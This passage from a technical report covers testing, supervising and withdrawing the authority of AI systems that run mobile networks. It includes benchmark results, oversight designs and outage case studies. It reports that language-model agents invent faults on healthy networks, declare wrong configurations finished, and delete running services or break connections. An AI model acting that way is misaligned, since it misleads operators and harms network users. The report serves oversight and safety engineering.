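| Replay of past data | Engineers compare them with records | Wrong switch-offs stay within the limit around every cell, on weeks kept out of training |
| Simulation or digital twin | Simulated cells carry them out | No hard constraint broken on 1,000 simulated nights, including nights with failed coverage cells |
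| Shadow mode | The system logs them and does nothing else | Four weeks with every choice on time and no proposal that would have broken a hard constraint |
| Recommendations with approval | An engineer accepts or rejects each one | A month with no harmful proposal, and measured data rates close to the predicted ones |
| A few cells | Six cells obey without approval | Two months with service no worse than around similar cells under the old rule, and a successful rollback drill |
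| Wider release | Twenty cells obey, then all sixty | The same result at each size before the next increase |

### What each stage can reveal

Reiss and colleagues replayed records from 70 European cells. Replay needs few resources and can cover a year of nights in hours, so it is well suited to finding bad thresholds and crashes caused by missing data. But the records only contain what the network did at the time. If cell 37 was on all night, engineers have to estimate how its neighbours would have performed without it, as Reiss and colleagues did.

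A simulation calculates the effects of each choice. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular network that engineers keep up to date with that network's measurements. Either can show a conflict between the application and another one, or what happens if a coverage cell fails while the capacity cells above it are asleep, but only if its model includes those effects. In *NetArena*, Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on emulators, which imitate network equipment in software. They do not claim that success on an emulator means an agent is ready for deployment, because real networks add noisy or missing measurements, mixed tools and hidden dependencies. Engineers can also test the simulator by checking its predictions against nights when cells really were off.

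In shadow mode the application receives live data and makes decisions in real time, but the network does not carry them out. This reveals late measurements, broken counters and missed deadlines, but not the consequences of acting on the decisions. It also distorts the application's later decisions. For example, after the application decides to switch off cell 37 at 02:15, the 02:30 readings still show the cell carrying traffic, so shadow mode never properly tests how the application decides when to wake it.

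In the approval stage, the application's proposals affect the network for the first time. An engineer could easily review the proposals for ten cells, since 240 a night at ten seconds each take 40 minutes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and computing services, lists what the reviewer should receive: the change, its preconditions, the checks it has passed, a plan for a small-scale trial, the triggers and steps for undoing it, and links to the evidence. Good service at this stage doesn't show that the application is safe without review, because the engineer may have rejected its worst proposals. The operator should count every harmful proposal as a failure, including those the engineer rejected.

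Releasing the application on the six cells tests it without that filter. They should include difficult ones, such as a cell near the hospital. The operator also needs similar cells elsewhere for comparison, since traffic may change for other reasons. Engineers should monitor the network during the change as well, because Bilal and colleagues point out that a network can be safe before and after an update and still break a limit in between.

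A trial on six cells provides little evidence of what will happen when all sixty sleep, because neighbouring cells that are still on can carry the six cells' traffic. The wider release is therefore also done in stages. Even a full release tests the system only under the conditions that have occurred so far, so the operator still needs a way to withdraw the AI's authority later.

### How many trials are enough

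Suppose the application makes *n* choices and none does harm. If each choice has the same chance *p* of being harmful and the choices are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a harmful action, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 actions a day, that would mean about ten harmful ones a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show it.

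| Ceiling on the harmful rate | Trials needed if none does harm | Trials needed if one does | Harm still possible at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1 every ten days |

The calculation also assumes that engineers notice every harmful action. If they notice only half, as could happen when phones lose their signal, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions after 3,000 apparently clean trials is 1 in 500.

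The assumption that choices are independent is the most likely to fail. At 1,440 choices a night, the application makes 3,000 in just over two nights, but they are far from 3,000 independent tests. Neighbouring cells share users, and switching one off adds load to the next. On a single night, all sixty cells also share the weather, the football results and the feed of load measurements. Cell 37 at 02:30 is nearly the same case as it was at 02:15. Almost every choice will therefore be right when conditions are easy, and many will be wrong at once if the feed breaks.

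A cautious engineer could count each night as one trial. Two nights without harm are then compatible with harm on up to 78% of nights. Thirty such nights lower that limit to about 10%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%.

Choices made on the same night are correlated but not identical, so the effective number of independent choices lies between the number of nights and the total number of choices. A common approximation divides the number of choices by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of choices per night and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.01, a night's 1,440 choices count as about 94 independent ones, and the operator needs 32 nights to reach 3,000. The formula is a rough guide for rare events, and nobody knows *ρ* beforehand, but it shows why an operator learns more from spreading a trial over more nights, seasons and districts than from adding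 cells on the same night.

No practical trial can rule out very rare harm, so to guard against it the operator has to rely on hard constraints and on limits to how much the application can switch off at once.

### How language-model agents perform at diagnosis

Agents that repair faults or change router settings need the same stages. Most published evidence on them comes from emulated networks, so it belongs to the simulation stage.

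*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) reports tests of three models on 150 incidents, including failed links, wrong settings and attacks. The best model, GPT-5, detected a problem in 89% of cases, located the faulty device in 68.7% and found the root cause in 55.3%. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 74%, 36% and 22%. When the networks grew from about 11 devices to about 101, the models still detected problems well but had more trouble locating and explaining them. An agent that acted on each of GPT-5's diagnoses would often have repaired the wrong thing, though the benchmark did not test repairs.

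Every incident in that benchmark contained a real fault. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) added 72 cases in which the network was healthy and a user's complaint was mistaken. The study tested three agents: SADE, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of diagnostic playbooks; Claude Code, running the same model without the playbooks; and ReAct, a simpler loop of reasoning and tool use built on GPT-5.

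When the fault was real and the complaint was accurate, the agents averaged 0.93 on a score that combines the diagnosis with the quality of its explanation. They did about as well when the complaint blamed the wrong device, because the real fault left evidence they could find. These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 55% on the earlier benchmark, which gave its agents no complaint to start from and used different faults and scoring.

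On healthy networks, the agents often disproved the complaint and then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. The table gives the share of completed runs in which they reported a fault that did not exist.

| Complaint about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, sure of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
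| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

The agents handled confident mistakes more easily than vague ones because they could test a definite claim. Claude Code ran out of turns in 49% of its runs on the vaguest complaints, so its 74% result covers only the half that finished. The agents only wrote diagnoses, which another language model graded. Still, an operator that lets such an agent make repairs should include plenty of false alarms in its tests to learn how often the agent tries to repair a working network.

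### How they perform at changing settings

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 configuration tasks on small emulated networks, checking whether the finished network did what the instructions required. It covered four models, each with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for 3,840 runs in all. The best set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning off, passed every check on 85.2% of tasks. The worst used a small model that an operator could run on its own computers, and passed every check on 4.6%.

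DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate fell to 73.8% with reasoning turned on, partly because the agent sometimes gave up after formatting a command incorrectly. Operators therefore have to test the exact set-up they will use, including whether reasoning is on.

The best agent declared a wrong configuration finished in 3.3% of runs. In another 11.5%, it used up its 20 turns with the network still wrong. On a live network, running out of turns could leave a half-finished change that someone or something would have to undo. Liu and colleagues exclude rollback from their benchmark. They judge only the final state, so a brief outage on the way to a correct result would not count against an agent.

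*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) looks for some of this missing harm by applying an agent's commands a second time. In one example, the commands first silence all of a router's connections to its neighbours and then reopen one. This does no damage on a new router, but it can briefly break a connection on a working one, even though the final settings are identical. The four agents tested could solve basic tasks, but on expert ones they repeated useless commands or destroyed parts they had already got right.

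Zhou and colleagues check safety after every step. Their agents, built on the older models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, averaged only 13 to 38% on large, realistic sets of tasks. One assigned wrong addresses and broke connections that had been working. Another deleted a running piece of software and interrupted its service. In one type of task, two agents looked about equally safe on 150 queries, but one was noticeably less safe on 2,000. Small trials can therefore mislead even in an emulator, where queries are much closer to independent than a night's cell choices are.

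Network size is a separate obstacle. *RoutingBench* (2026) covers data-centre networks of up to 50,000 routers, the size at which GPT-5.4 reached its limit. The benchmark defines the limit as the point where a quarter of tasks either exceed the model's working memory or take more than an hour. Newer models will probably raise many of these scores, but a system that scores higher in an emulator can still move only to the next stage.

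### A contract for each degree of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues propose a contract that ties what an agent may do to what it must first demonstrate. Their four roles correspond only roughly to the degrees of delegation used earlier in this report. The copilot and the analyst leave every change to people. The planner-executor makes limited changes, usually after review, and the closed-loop controller acts continuously without approval.

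| Role | Tools | Evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summaries, suggested queries | Observations with their source and age | Source citations, removal of sensitive data, rate limits | A record of the evidence; nothing to roll back |
| Analyst | The above, plus diagnostic tools | Competing explanations and checks for contradictions | Rules for stopping and escalating; no unsupervised changes | A report that includes rejected explanations |
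| Planner-executor | The above, plus drafting changes and using approved safe controls | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate and evidence for rollback | Policy and safety checks outside the model | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation period |
| Closed-loop controller | Continuous measurement and action within a narrow range | Live monitoring, the trigger for each action, proof of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, regular audits | Signed log of actions and rollbacks; review of repeated actions |

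Once the energy application acts alone, it would be a closed-loop controller, so it would need a signed log and automatic rollback, such as waking every cell if failed call attempts rise.

The contract is a proposal, and the survey shows that researchers have tested little of it. Bilal and colleagues found 13 agent systems with an operational evaluation: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. None of the 13 studies tested the full chain of proposing a change, verifying it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them, but an operator can't assume they did and should rehearse rollback on its own network before releasing the system to a few cells.

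### What the operator needs in place first

The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association of operators, suppliers and research institutes, published two documents on these preparations in 2026. Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks* describes one of them, which sets out five levels of AI adoption and matches each to a stage of "cloud-native" maturity. These levels are different from the autonomy Levels used earlier. Cloud-native software consists of small parts that run on shared computers and can be replaced separately by engineers.

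For each adoption level, NGMN lists requirements for technology, people, skills and culture. These include new staff skills, rules for responsible AI use, redesigned working procedures, and clear targets with measured business results. Cloud-native software suits staged release because an operator that can replace one component at a time can also quickly restore its previous version. An application like the one in the running example needs less of this, since it only sends on/off commands to existing equipment.

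The other document covered in Telecompaper's *NGMN outlines agentic AI roadmap towards Level 4 autonomy in mobile networks* is a framework for choosing the components of an agent-based system. It compares open-source software and the relevant standards. This preparation makes testing possible, but an operator could meet every requirement and still have an agent that reports nonexistent faults.

### Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian

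RAN Guardian is a group of AI agents that prepares Deutsche Telekom's mobile network for large public events. In its 2025 launch announcement, the company describes three steps. One agent searches websites and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors the load in real time and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

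The system therefore both recommends and executes changes, but the announcement describes no approval step between the two. It mentions "intelligent interaction" between experts and AI, which could mean that an engineer approves every change or only reads a report afterwards. Mobile Europe's account of the original plan is no more specific, describing the agent as "making recommendations or autonomously implementing corrective actions". Deutsche Telekom called the agent "tested and verified" when first announcing it in February 2025, which could mean anything from a replay to a live trial.

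Approval matters here because some of the information comes from outside the operator. Bilal and colleagues class such text as untrusted and would not let it lead to a change without an independent check. Deutsche Telekom says the agent automatically verifies what it has gathered. If the same agent gathers and verifies the information, a convincing false report of a concert might pass the check.

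The company's best-known figure is that processes that took "roughly an hour" now take a few minutes. It does not specify which processes, how many cases it measured, or whether the time runs until a recommendation or a working repair. If an engineer used to spend 55 minutes collecting event and antenna data and five minutes changing a setting, automating only the collection would produce the claimed reduction, and the engineer would still make every change. Because a fast change can still be wrong, data rates and failed calls at similar events with and without the agent would be better evidence that it helps customers.

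### Indosat's fault handling

The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison has published more results, though they are also company figures. They come from a project that the equipment vendor Huawei led with Indosat and three other operators. According to TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value*, agents investigate a fault, find its cause with a digital twin, draw up a repair plan and start an automatic process that compensates for failed cells. In live operation at Indosat, the system resolves nearly 40% of alarms and incidents without human help. The company also reports that average repair time is 15% shorter, its control centre is 20% more efficient and it saves about $2 million a year.

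If the 40% of incidents handled automatically had been typical and the system now fixed them instantly, the average repair time would have fallen by about 40%. It fell by 15%, which suggests that the system mostly handles faults that people already fixed quickly, or that its repairs still take time, unless the two figures cover different sets of incidents. Some alarms also clear without any action, and TM Forum does not say whether the 40% includes them.

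Neither Indosat's results nor Deutsche Telekom's launch announcement gives the number of automatic actions, or the number that did harm or had to be reversed. Without those counts, another operator can't calculate even a rough upper limit on how often such actions do harm.

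## Supervising the system and taking control back

After release, people can supervise an AI system in three ways. They can approve every action beforehand, approve only the exceptions, or let the system act and check the results. These roughly match human-in-the-loop control, supervised control and high delegation, and the number of staff needed differs greatly between them.

Suppose the AI agents that repair faults across a region make 600 proposals a day, and an engineer needs four minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 40 hours a day, which is full-time work for five engineers. If 90% need no approval, reviewing the remaining 60 takes four hours.

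| Form of supervision | What people review each day | Time | When they can stop a harmful action | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 600 proposals | 40 hours | Before it happens | One bad proposal among hundreds of good ones |
| Approval of exceptions | 60 proposals | 4 hours | Before it happens, if it reaches them | Anything the sorting rule treats as routine |
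| Supervision of results | Alarms, measurements and 30 past actions | 2 hours, plus the alarms | Only afterwards | Harm that no measurement records |

The four-hour estimate is probably too low, because the remaining proposals are the difficult ones. If four minutes was the average over all 600 proposals, and the 60 exceptions take 15 minutes each, the exceptions account for 15 of the original 40 hours. Exceptions also tend to arrive together. If a storm produces 30 in an hour, one engineer will still have 15 waiting at the end of it, even at four minutes each. The operator needs enough staff for such days, or a safe default for proposals that nobody has time to review.

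Someone also has to decide which proposals count as exceptions. If the system refers only the cases it is unsure about to people, it will carry out its confident mistakes. A rule outside the system, such as Sharma's scores, avoids this problem but will still miss some harmful proposals. Suppose six of the 600 daily proposals are harmful and the rule catches five. One harmful action then goes ahead each day, and people can find it only by its results. Checking a random 5% of past actions gives them about an even chance of finding at least one within two weeks, so alarms on failed calls and data rates have to reveal most of the harm sooner.

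Few operators seem ready to rely on results alone. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports a survey by TM Forum and the IBM Institute for Business Value in which 72% of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that it was.

### Can the reviewer still judge?

Reviewing exceptions protects customers only if the engineer can tell a good proposal from a bad one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation weakens this ability. The paper is about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft, but its argument applies to any control room.

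Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, as well as the new tasks of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary work because something has already gone wrong. Yet skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

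A person who takes over suddenly also lacks an overview of the current situation. Plant workers used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who answers an alarm at 02:20 does not have time to do this.

Watching the system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do this, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides better than people do, since the person has no good way to check its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

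That last step is weaker for agents that still make mistakes an engineer would spot, such as blaming a healthy network for a user's mistaken complaint, but it becomes stronger as the agents improve. The loss of practice starts straight away. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 concerns a particular rare fault. When five engineers reviewed every proposal, each saw the fault about every eight days. If the agents now handle nine in ten of these cases alone, each engineer sees it about every 12 weeks. Cutting the team to one person would shorten that to 17 days but leave no colleagues to call during a large failure.

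Bainbridge suggested letting people control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. For the regional team, deciding a tenth of the 540 routine proposals by hand would take 3.6 hours a day. The engineers would learn most if they decided each case before seeing the agents' answer. Simulators help with rare faults that the trainers know about, but they can't reproduce unknown faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies as well. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

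The studies Bainbridge reviewed do not show that people always trust a computer too much. In Ephrath's study, people performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young found that people did better controlling a single loop by hand, but that an autopilot improved results in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Sinaiko observed that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

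Bainbridge gives no error rates for these studies, and none of them concerns a telecom control room. An operator can measure its own reviewers by adding a few deliberately bad proposals to the queue and blocking them from the network even if they are approved. If engineers approve three out of 20, the best estimate is that they miss 15%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Engineers should know that these tests exist. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

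### Automatic fallback or human authority

If people lose practice and can't watch for long, handing control to them in an emergency looks like a poor plan. Using the example of driverless cars, Tan argues that the worst arrangement is a car that drives well enough for the driver to stop paying attention but still depends on the driver when it fails. A car that hands control back must detect that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, which Tan considers harder than driving. Engineers found it more practical to build cars that can reach a safe state on their own.

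Tan therefore recommends switching to a verified fallback that doesn't use AI, rather than handing control to a person under time pressure. The system then performs no worse than its fallback if the switch is quick and reversible and the AI has not corrupted data that the fallback uses. Tan offers no accident figures for the claims about cars. Bainbridge similarly concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If the process can safely wait several minutes, people have time to work out what is happening.

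*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) starts from human authority instead. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The March 2026 version gives two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, so it has lapsed unless it has been renewed. Smith and Pai, who work for the California company Arrcus, say the ideas come from operating such systems on live networks, but they give no results.

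The draft covers agents that consult a language model and then change the settings of a router or similar device without approval for each action. A person must be able to withdraw the agent's authority immediately at any time, and the agent may not ask for confirmation first. Separate controls must allow a person to stop the agent completely, pause its repairs while it keeps monitoring, change its settings, and update its record of what is normal. If one control fails, the others must still work. The next table gives the main rules for when the agent must hold back.

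| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| It is unsure whether an action would help | Takes no action and escalates |
| Its action has not improved matters | Restores the previous state and escalates |
| Two or more critical routing alarms appear together | Monitors and alerts only, because the network may be repairing itself |
| It has made five repairs in an hour and faults remain | Escalates (the operator may raise the limit to 20) |
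| It can't reach the language model or can't notify anyone | Keeps monitoring but makes no repairs |
| It can't write to its permanent log | Keeps a local log and does nothing else |
| It receives no measurements | Shuts down safely |

Repairs are off by default, and the operator has to change two settings to turn them on. Some actions remain forbidden even if a person tells the agent to do them, including changes to routing policy and to the connections engineers use to manage the device. This doesn't reduce human authority much, since engineers can still make those changes themselves.

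Both positions call for taking the AI out of action when something is wrong, and Smith and Pai also let the agent undo a failed repair without waiting for a person. The positions differ mainly on what the network does next. Doing nothing after stopping a repair agent leaves the fault as it was, but doing nothing after stopping the energy application can cause harm. If an engineer stops the application at 02:20 while 25 cells are asleep, and nothing else happens, those cells will still be asleep during the morning rush. The operator therefore also needs Tan's fallback, in this case a simple program that wakes the cells.

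The draft's rate limits could cause the same problem if an operator copied them unchanged. By default, an agent may act on the same target at most three times in 24 hours. An application that switched cell 37 off, on and off again would have used all three actions and could not switch it back on. The limit should count only switch-offs.

An automatic fallback can also be dangerous if it can override a person. If a technician has locked cell 37 off to work next to its antenna, a fallback rule that wakes every cell would switch the transmitter on. Smith and Pai's principle that no automated action may override a person's stop should therefore apply to the fallback too. Some systems have no good automatic fallback. When a repair agent fails on an unfamiliar fault, often the only alternative is an engineer, so the operator still has to pay for engineers to get the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

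### Withdrawing authority

The operator should decide in advance under what conditions to withdraw the system's authority, because people under pressure tend to wait for one more reading. The thresholds below are examples.

| Signal | Threshold | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call attempts in one area | 50% above normal for that time of night | Wake the area's capacity cells |
| The same signal in several areas | Three areas at once | Wake all sixty cells |
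| Age of the load data | 20 minutes | Stop switching cells off, and wake those whose neighbours' load is unknown |
| Failure of a coverage cell | Any | Wake the capacity cells over the same area |
| Repeated switching of one cell | More than two changes in an hour | Keep it on until an engineer has investigated |
| Data rate around one cell | Below the limit on three nights in a week | Return to approval of every switch-off there |

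Most of these responses take back only some control, which makes people more willing to use them early. TelecomTV described a TM Forum hackathon where the winning team demonstrated a similar arrangement in a simulated network. The team's controls stopped agents that exceeded set limits, including those on spending and drift, and passed the decision to a person.

A low threshold causes false alarms. Suppose the town has ten areas, each with 24 readings a night, and a healthy area has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each reading. The operator can expect about 2.4 false alarms a night. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts this to about one every six weeks if the readings are independent, but it delays the response by 15 minutes. A false alarm in one area does little harm, so a single high reading should be enough to trigger an alarm there.

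For the same reason, any engineer on duty should be able to pause or stop the application without asking for permission. Restoring the application's authority should be harder. A named manager should first establish what went wrong, and the application should then return through the later release stages rather than go straight back to all sixty cells.

A full withdrawal could follow these steps:

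1. Block the application's commands at the checking program, which holds the credentials for the radio equipment. This works even if the application has frozen.
2. Cancel actions that the checker has approved but not yet sent.
3. Wake the sleeping cells in groups, leaving out any that a technician has locked. Six groups of ten, two minutes apart, take ten minutes to start.
4. Confirm with measurements from outside the application that the cells are carrying traffic.
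5. Save the logs and the input data before anyone restarts the application.
6. Keep every cell on, or return to the old fixed rule, until engineers have found the cause.

### When engineers can't get in: Facebook, 2021

All of these steps assume that someone can reach the equipment. Facebook's engineers could not reach theirs during an outage on 4 October 2021, which was not caused by AI. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that someone doing routine maintenance had issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

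An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. If one of its smaller sites can't reach the data centres, the name servers there treat their own connection as faulty and stop announcing themselves to the internet. This makes sense when one site has a problem. With the backbone down, the name servers at every site stopped announcing themselves at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the name servers still worked. The operator of the sixty cells should therefore test its fallback with all of them switching together, not just one.

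The engineers had lost both their normal access and their out-of-band access, a separate route meant for emergencies. Facebook did not explain why the second route failed. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages stopped working too, because they depended on the name servers. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta employee (Richard, 2022).

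An operator can prohibit an AI agent from changing management connections, as Smith and Pai propose, and still lose access this way, because the command that cut off access changed the backbone rather than those connections. Emergency access has to work without the operator's own links, name servers and login system. Some engineers should also have a SIM card from another operator, so that the control room can call them when the operator's own network fails.

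The safest fallback is one that needs no access. In the running example, every switch-off could expire after 15 minutes unless the application renews it, and the base station would then wake the cell by itself. If the management system disappeared at 02:20, every sleeping cell would be awake by 02:35. The base stations would need to support such a timer.

Facebook also had to restore service gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Engineers drew on drills in which they had deliberately taken a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but no drill had covered the loss of the entire backbone. An operator should rehearse taking control back, at least once with the normal management connection unplugged.

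### When automation interferes with itself: AWS, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a fault in the timing of two conventional automated processes, so AI did not cause this one either.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. One program writes plans that list the addresses of its servers, and three independent copies of a second program put the latest plan into effect. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted outdated plans,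 including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address pointing to no servers, and the automation could not repair the problem.

Each process worked as designed, and the three copies were meant to make the system more reliable. The check failed because it was out of date, which is the danger Belter and Głąbowski's stored assumptions are meant to address. AI agents working in parallel could fail in the same way, even if each one makes good decisions.

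People had to make the repair. They identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, having first repaired some of their internal tools. Full recovery took until the following afternoon, partly because of other automatic systems. One of these tracks AWS's physical servers using renewable permissions called leases, many of which expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that they timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The 15-minute timers on the sixty cells could cause a smaller version of this problem, so they should expire at slightly different times.

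AWS engineers had to switch off another safety mechanism, an automatic failover system. Automatic tests had wrongly classed working equipment as faulty because new servers had joined before their network settings arrived, and the failover system then took usable capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. They needed authority over the safety mechanism as well as the system it protected. AWS also disabled the automation that had caused the original failure, in every region, until it could fix the fault.

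AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass the account information system if it failed to respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid answers, so the bypass never started and the site turned away legitimate users. An alarm that only checks for missing load data would have the same weakness, so the energy application also needs a test for implausible data, such as sixty cells that all report exactly zero load.

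### Has an AI decision caused a telecom outage?

A news search found no report by an operator or regulator that attributes a telecom outage to an AI system's decision. Two ABC Money articles link outages to AI or automation, but both rely on unnamed sources and neither is good evidence. *A Nationwide Sprint Outage In The U.S* (2026) suggests that an automated optimisation tool may have brought down part of T-Mobile's network, and *BT’s AI Upgrade Crashed 34 Public Services In One Day* (2026) blames an AI upgrade for failures at British councils and health services.

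ABC Money's *Inside The Verizon Outage* (2026) attributes the US operator's outage of 14 January 2026 to a line of AI-generated code and claims that Verizon acknowledged this. The claim remains unverified without confirmation from Verizon or the US regulator. Even if it is true, the AI wrote part of a software update that Verizon then released, and did not make a decision on the live network.

Ordinary causes can be just as damaging. According to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T*, the Australian operator Telstra admitted to a government enquiry that, before a nationwide mobile outage, it had ignored a supplier's warning that its network timing equipment needed a software upgrade or replacement.

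The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that AI decisions are safe. Most operators still give AI systems limited authority, so there have been few chances for a large failure. An operator might also describe a bad AI decision as a software fault. Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV that logs are not enough if an operator can't reconstruct the decision from them. Such an operator might not know that its AI had caused an outage.

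## When the system changes its own models, rules or code

To find out why a cell was off on a particular night, an operator needs to know which version of the system turned it off. This is easy if the vendor updates its software twice a year, but harder if a program replaced the model at 11 p.m. that night.

The test stages and forms of supervision described so far assume that people design a system, then release it, then run it. Retraining and rewriting turn this sequence into a loop, because measurements from one night's operation are used to design the next version. Tan compares this with self-driving cars. Each car runs software that it can't change, while the company collects data from the fleet, produces a new version, tests it in simulation and sends it to the cars. Tan concludes that autonomy belongs to this loop and not to the single car. Similarly, an engineer who inspects only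 the program now controlling the sixty cells will miss the process that produces next month's program.

### Four versions of one rule

In all four versions below, software switches cell 37 off and on. The versions differ in how the rule came about.

| Version | Who or what sets the rule | When | On what basis | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fixed threshold | The vendor's engineers | Before delivery | Stated reasoning about networks in general | The rule, and the reasoning if the vendor shares it |
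| Threshold tuned by the operator | The operator's engineers | A few times a year | Measurements from this network | The number and the measurements behind it |
| Policy retrained nightly | A training program that engineers set up | Every day | Patterns learned from recent traffic | The training data, the test results and the model's answer to any input |
| Code rewritten by an agent | The agent writes it, and tests select it | On request, or when a monitor detects a problem | A generated argument and test scores | Every line of code, the agent's explanation and the tests |

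Suppose a manager asks why cell 37 was off at 02:15. With the vendor's rule, an engineer can answer that the cell was using 40% of its capacity and the rule turns cells off below 50%. Only the vendor can explain why the threshold is 50%. With the tuned threshold, the operator's own engineers can show how many nights of slow service they measured at 50% and at 35%.

The retrained policy switched the cell off because the model estimated a 0.14 probability that the cell had to stay on, below the threshold of 0.2. The engineer can change the inputs to see what would have reversed the choice, but nobody gave a reason for any of the model's parameters.

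An agent that writes control code can also give reasons for it. For example, the program might switch a cell off after three falling load readings in a row, and the agent can explain why it chose three. But the agent may have written twenty candidates, each with an equally confident explanation, and kept the one with the best test scores. The explanation covers only why the agent proposed the rule. The rule is running because of its test scores, so a reviewer has to examine the tests at least as closely as the explanation.

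With nightly retraining, a trial tests the retraining program and its automatic checks rather than any particular model. A two-month trial on six cells would run about sixty different models, each for one night, and none of them would be the model that later controls all sixty cells. The trial's results stop being good evidence when something the retraining program depends on changes, such as the load measurements.

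A retrained policy can also learn from the effects of its own choices. While cell 37 is asleep, its load counter reads zero. If the training program treats that zero as a lack of demand, the next model will be more likely to switch the cell off, which produces more zeros. The operator can mark those readings as missing, but then it gradually runs out of data on the cells that sleep most. To get fresh data, the operator could keep three randomly chosen cells awake each night. This would cover each cell about every 20 nights and give up roughly 5% of the savings.

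### Remy: people state the goal and a program computes the rules

Programs were writing network rules well before language models could. Congestion control is the set of rules that determines how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If it sends too fast, queues build up in the network and data gets lost, and if it sends too slowly, capacity is wasted. For decades researchers wrote these rules by hand. Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), in *TCP ex Machina*, used a program called Remy to write them.

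People supplied Remy with three things. The first was a range of networks, for example with up to 16 senders sharing a link of 10 to 20 megabits a second and a round trip of 100 to 200 milliseconds. They also supplied a model of the traffic, in which each sender was active for about five seconds at a time, and an objective:

*U* = log(data rate) − *δ* · log(delay)

*δ* sets how much delay matters. At *δ* = 1, doubling the data rate makes up for doubling the delay. At *δ* = 10, it makes up for only about 7% more delay, and at *δ* = 0.1, for a thousandfold increase. Someone has to choose *δ*, and Remy can't check whether it reflects what users want.

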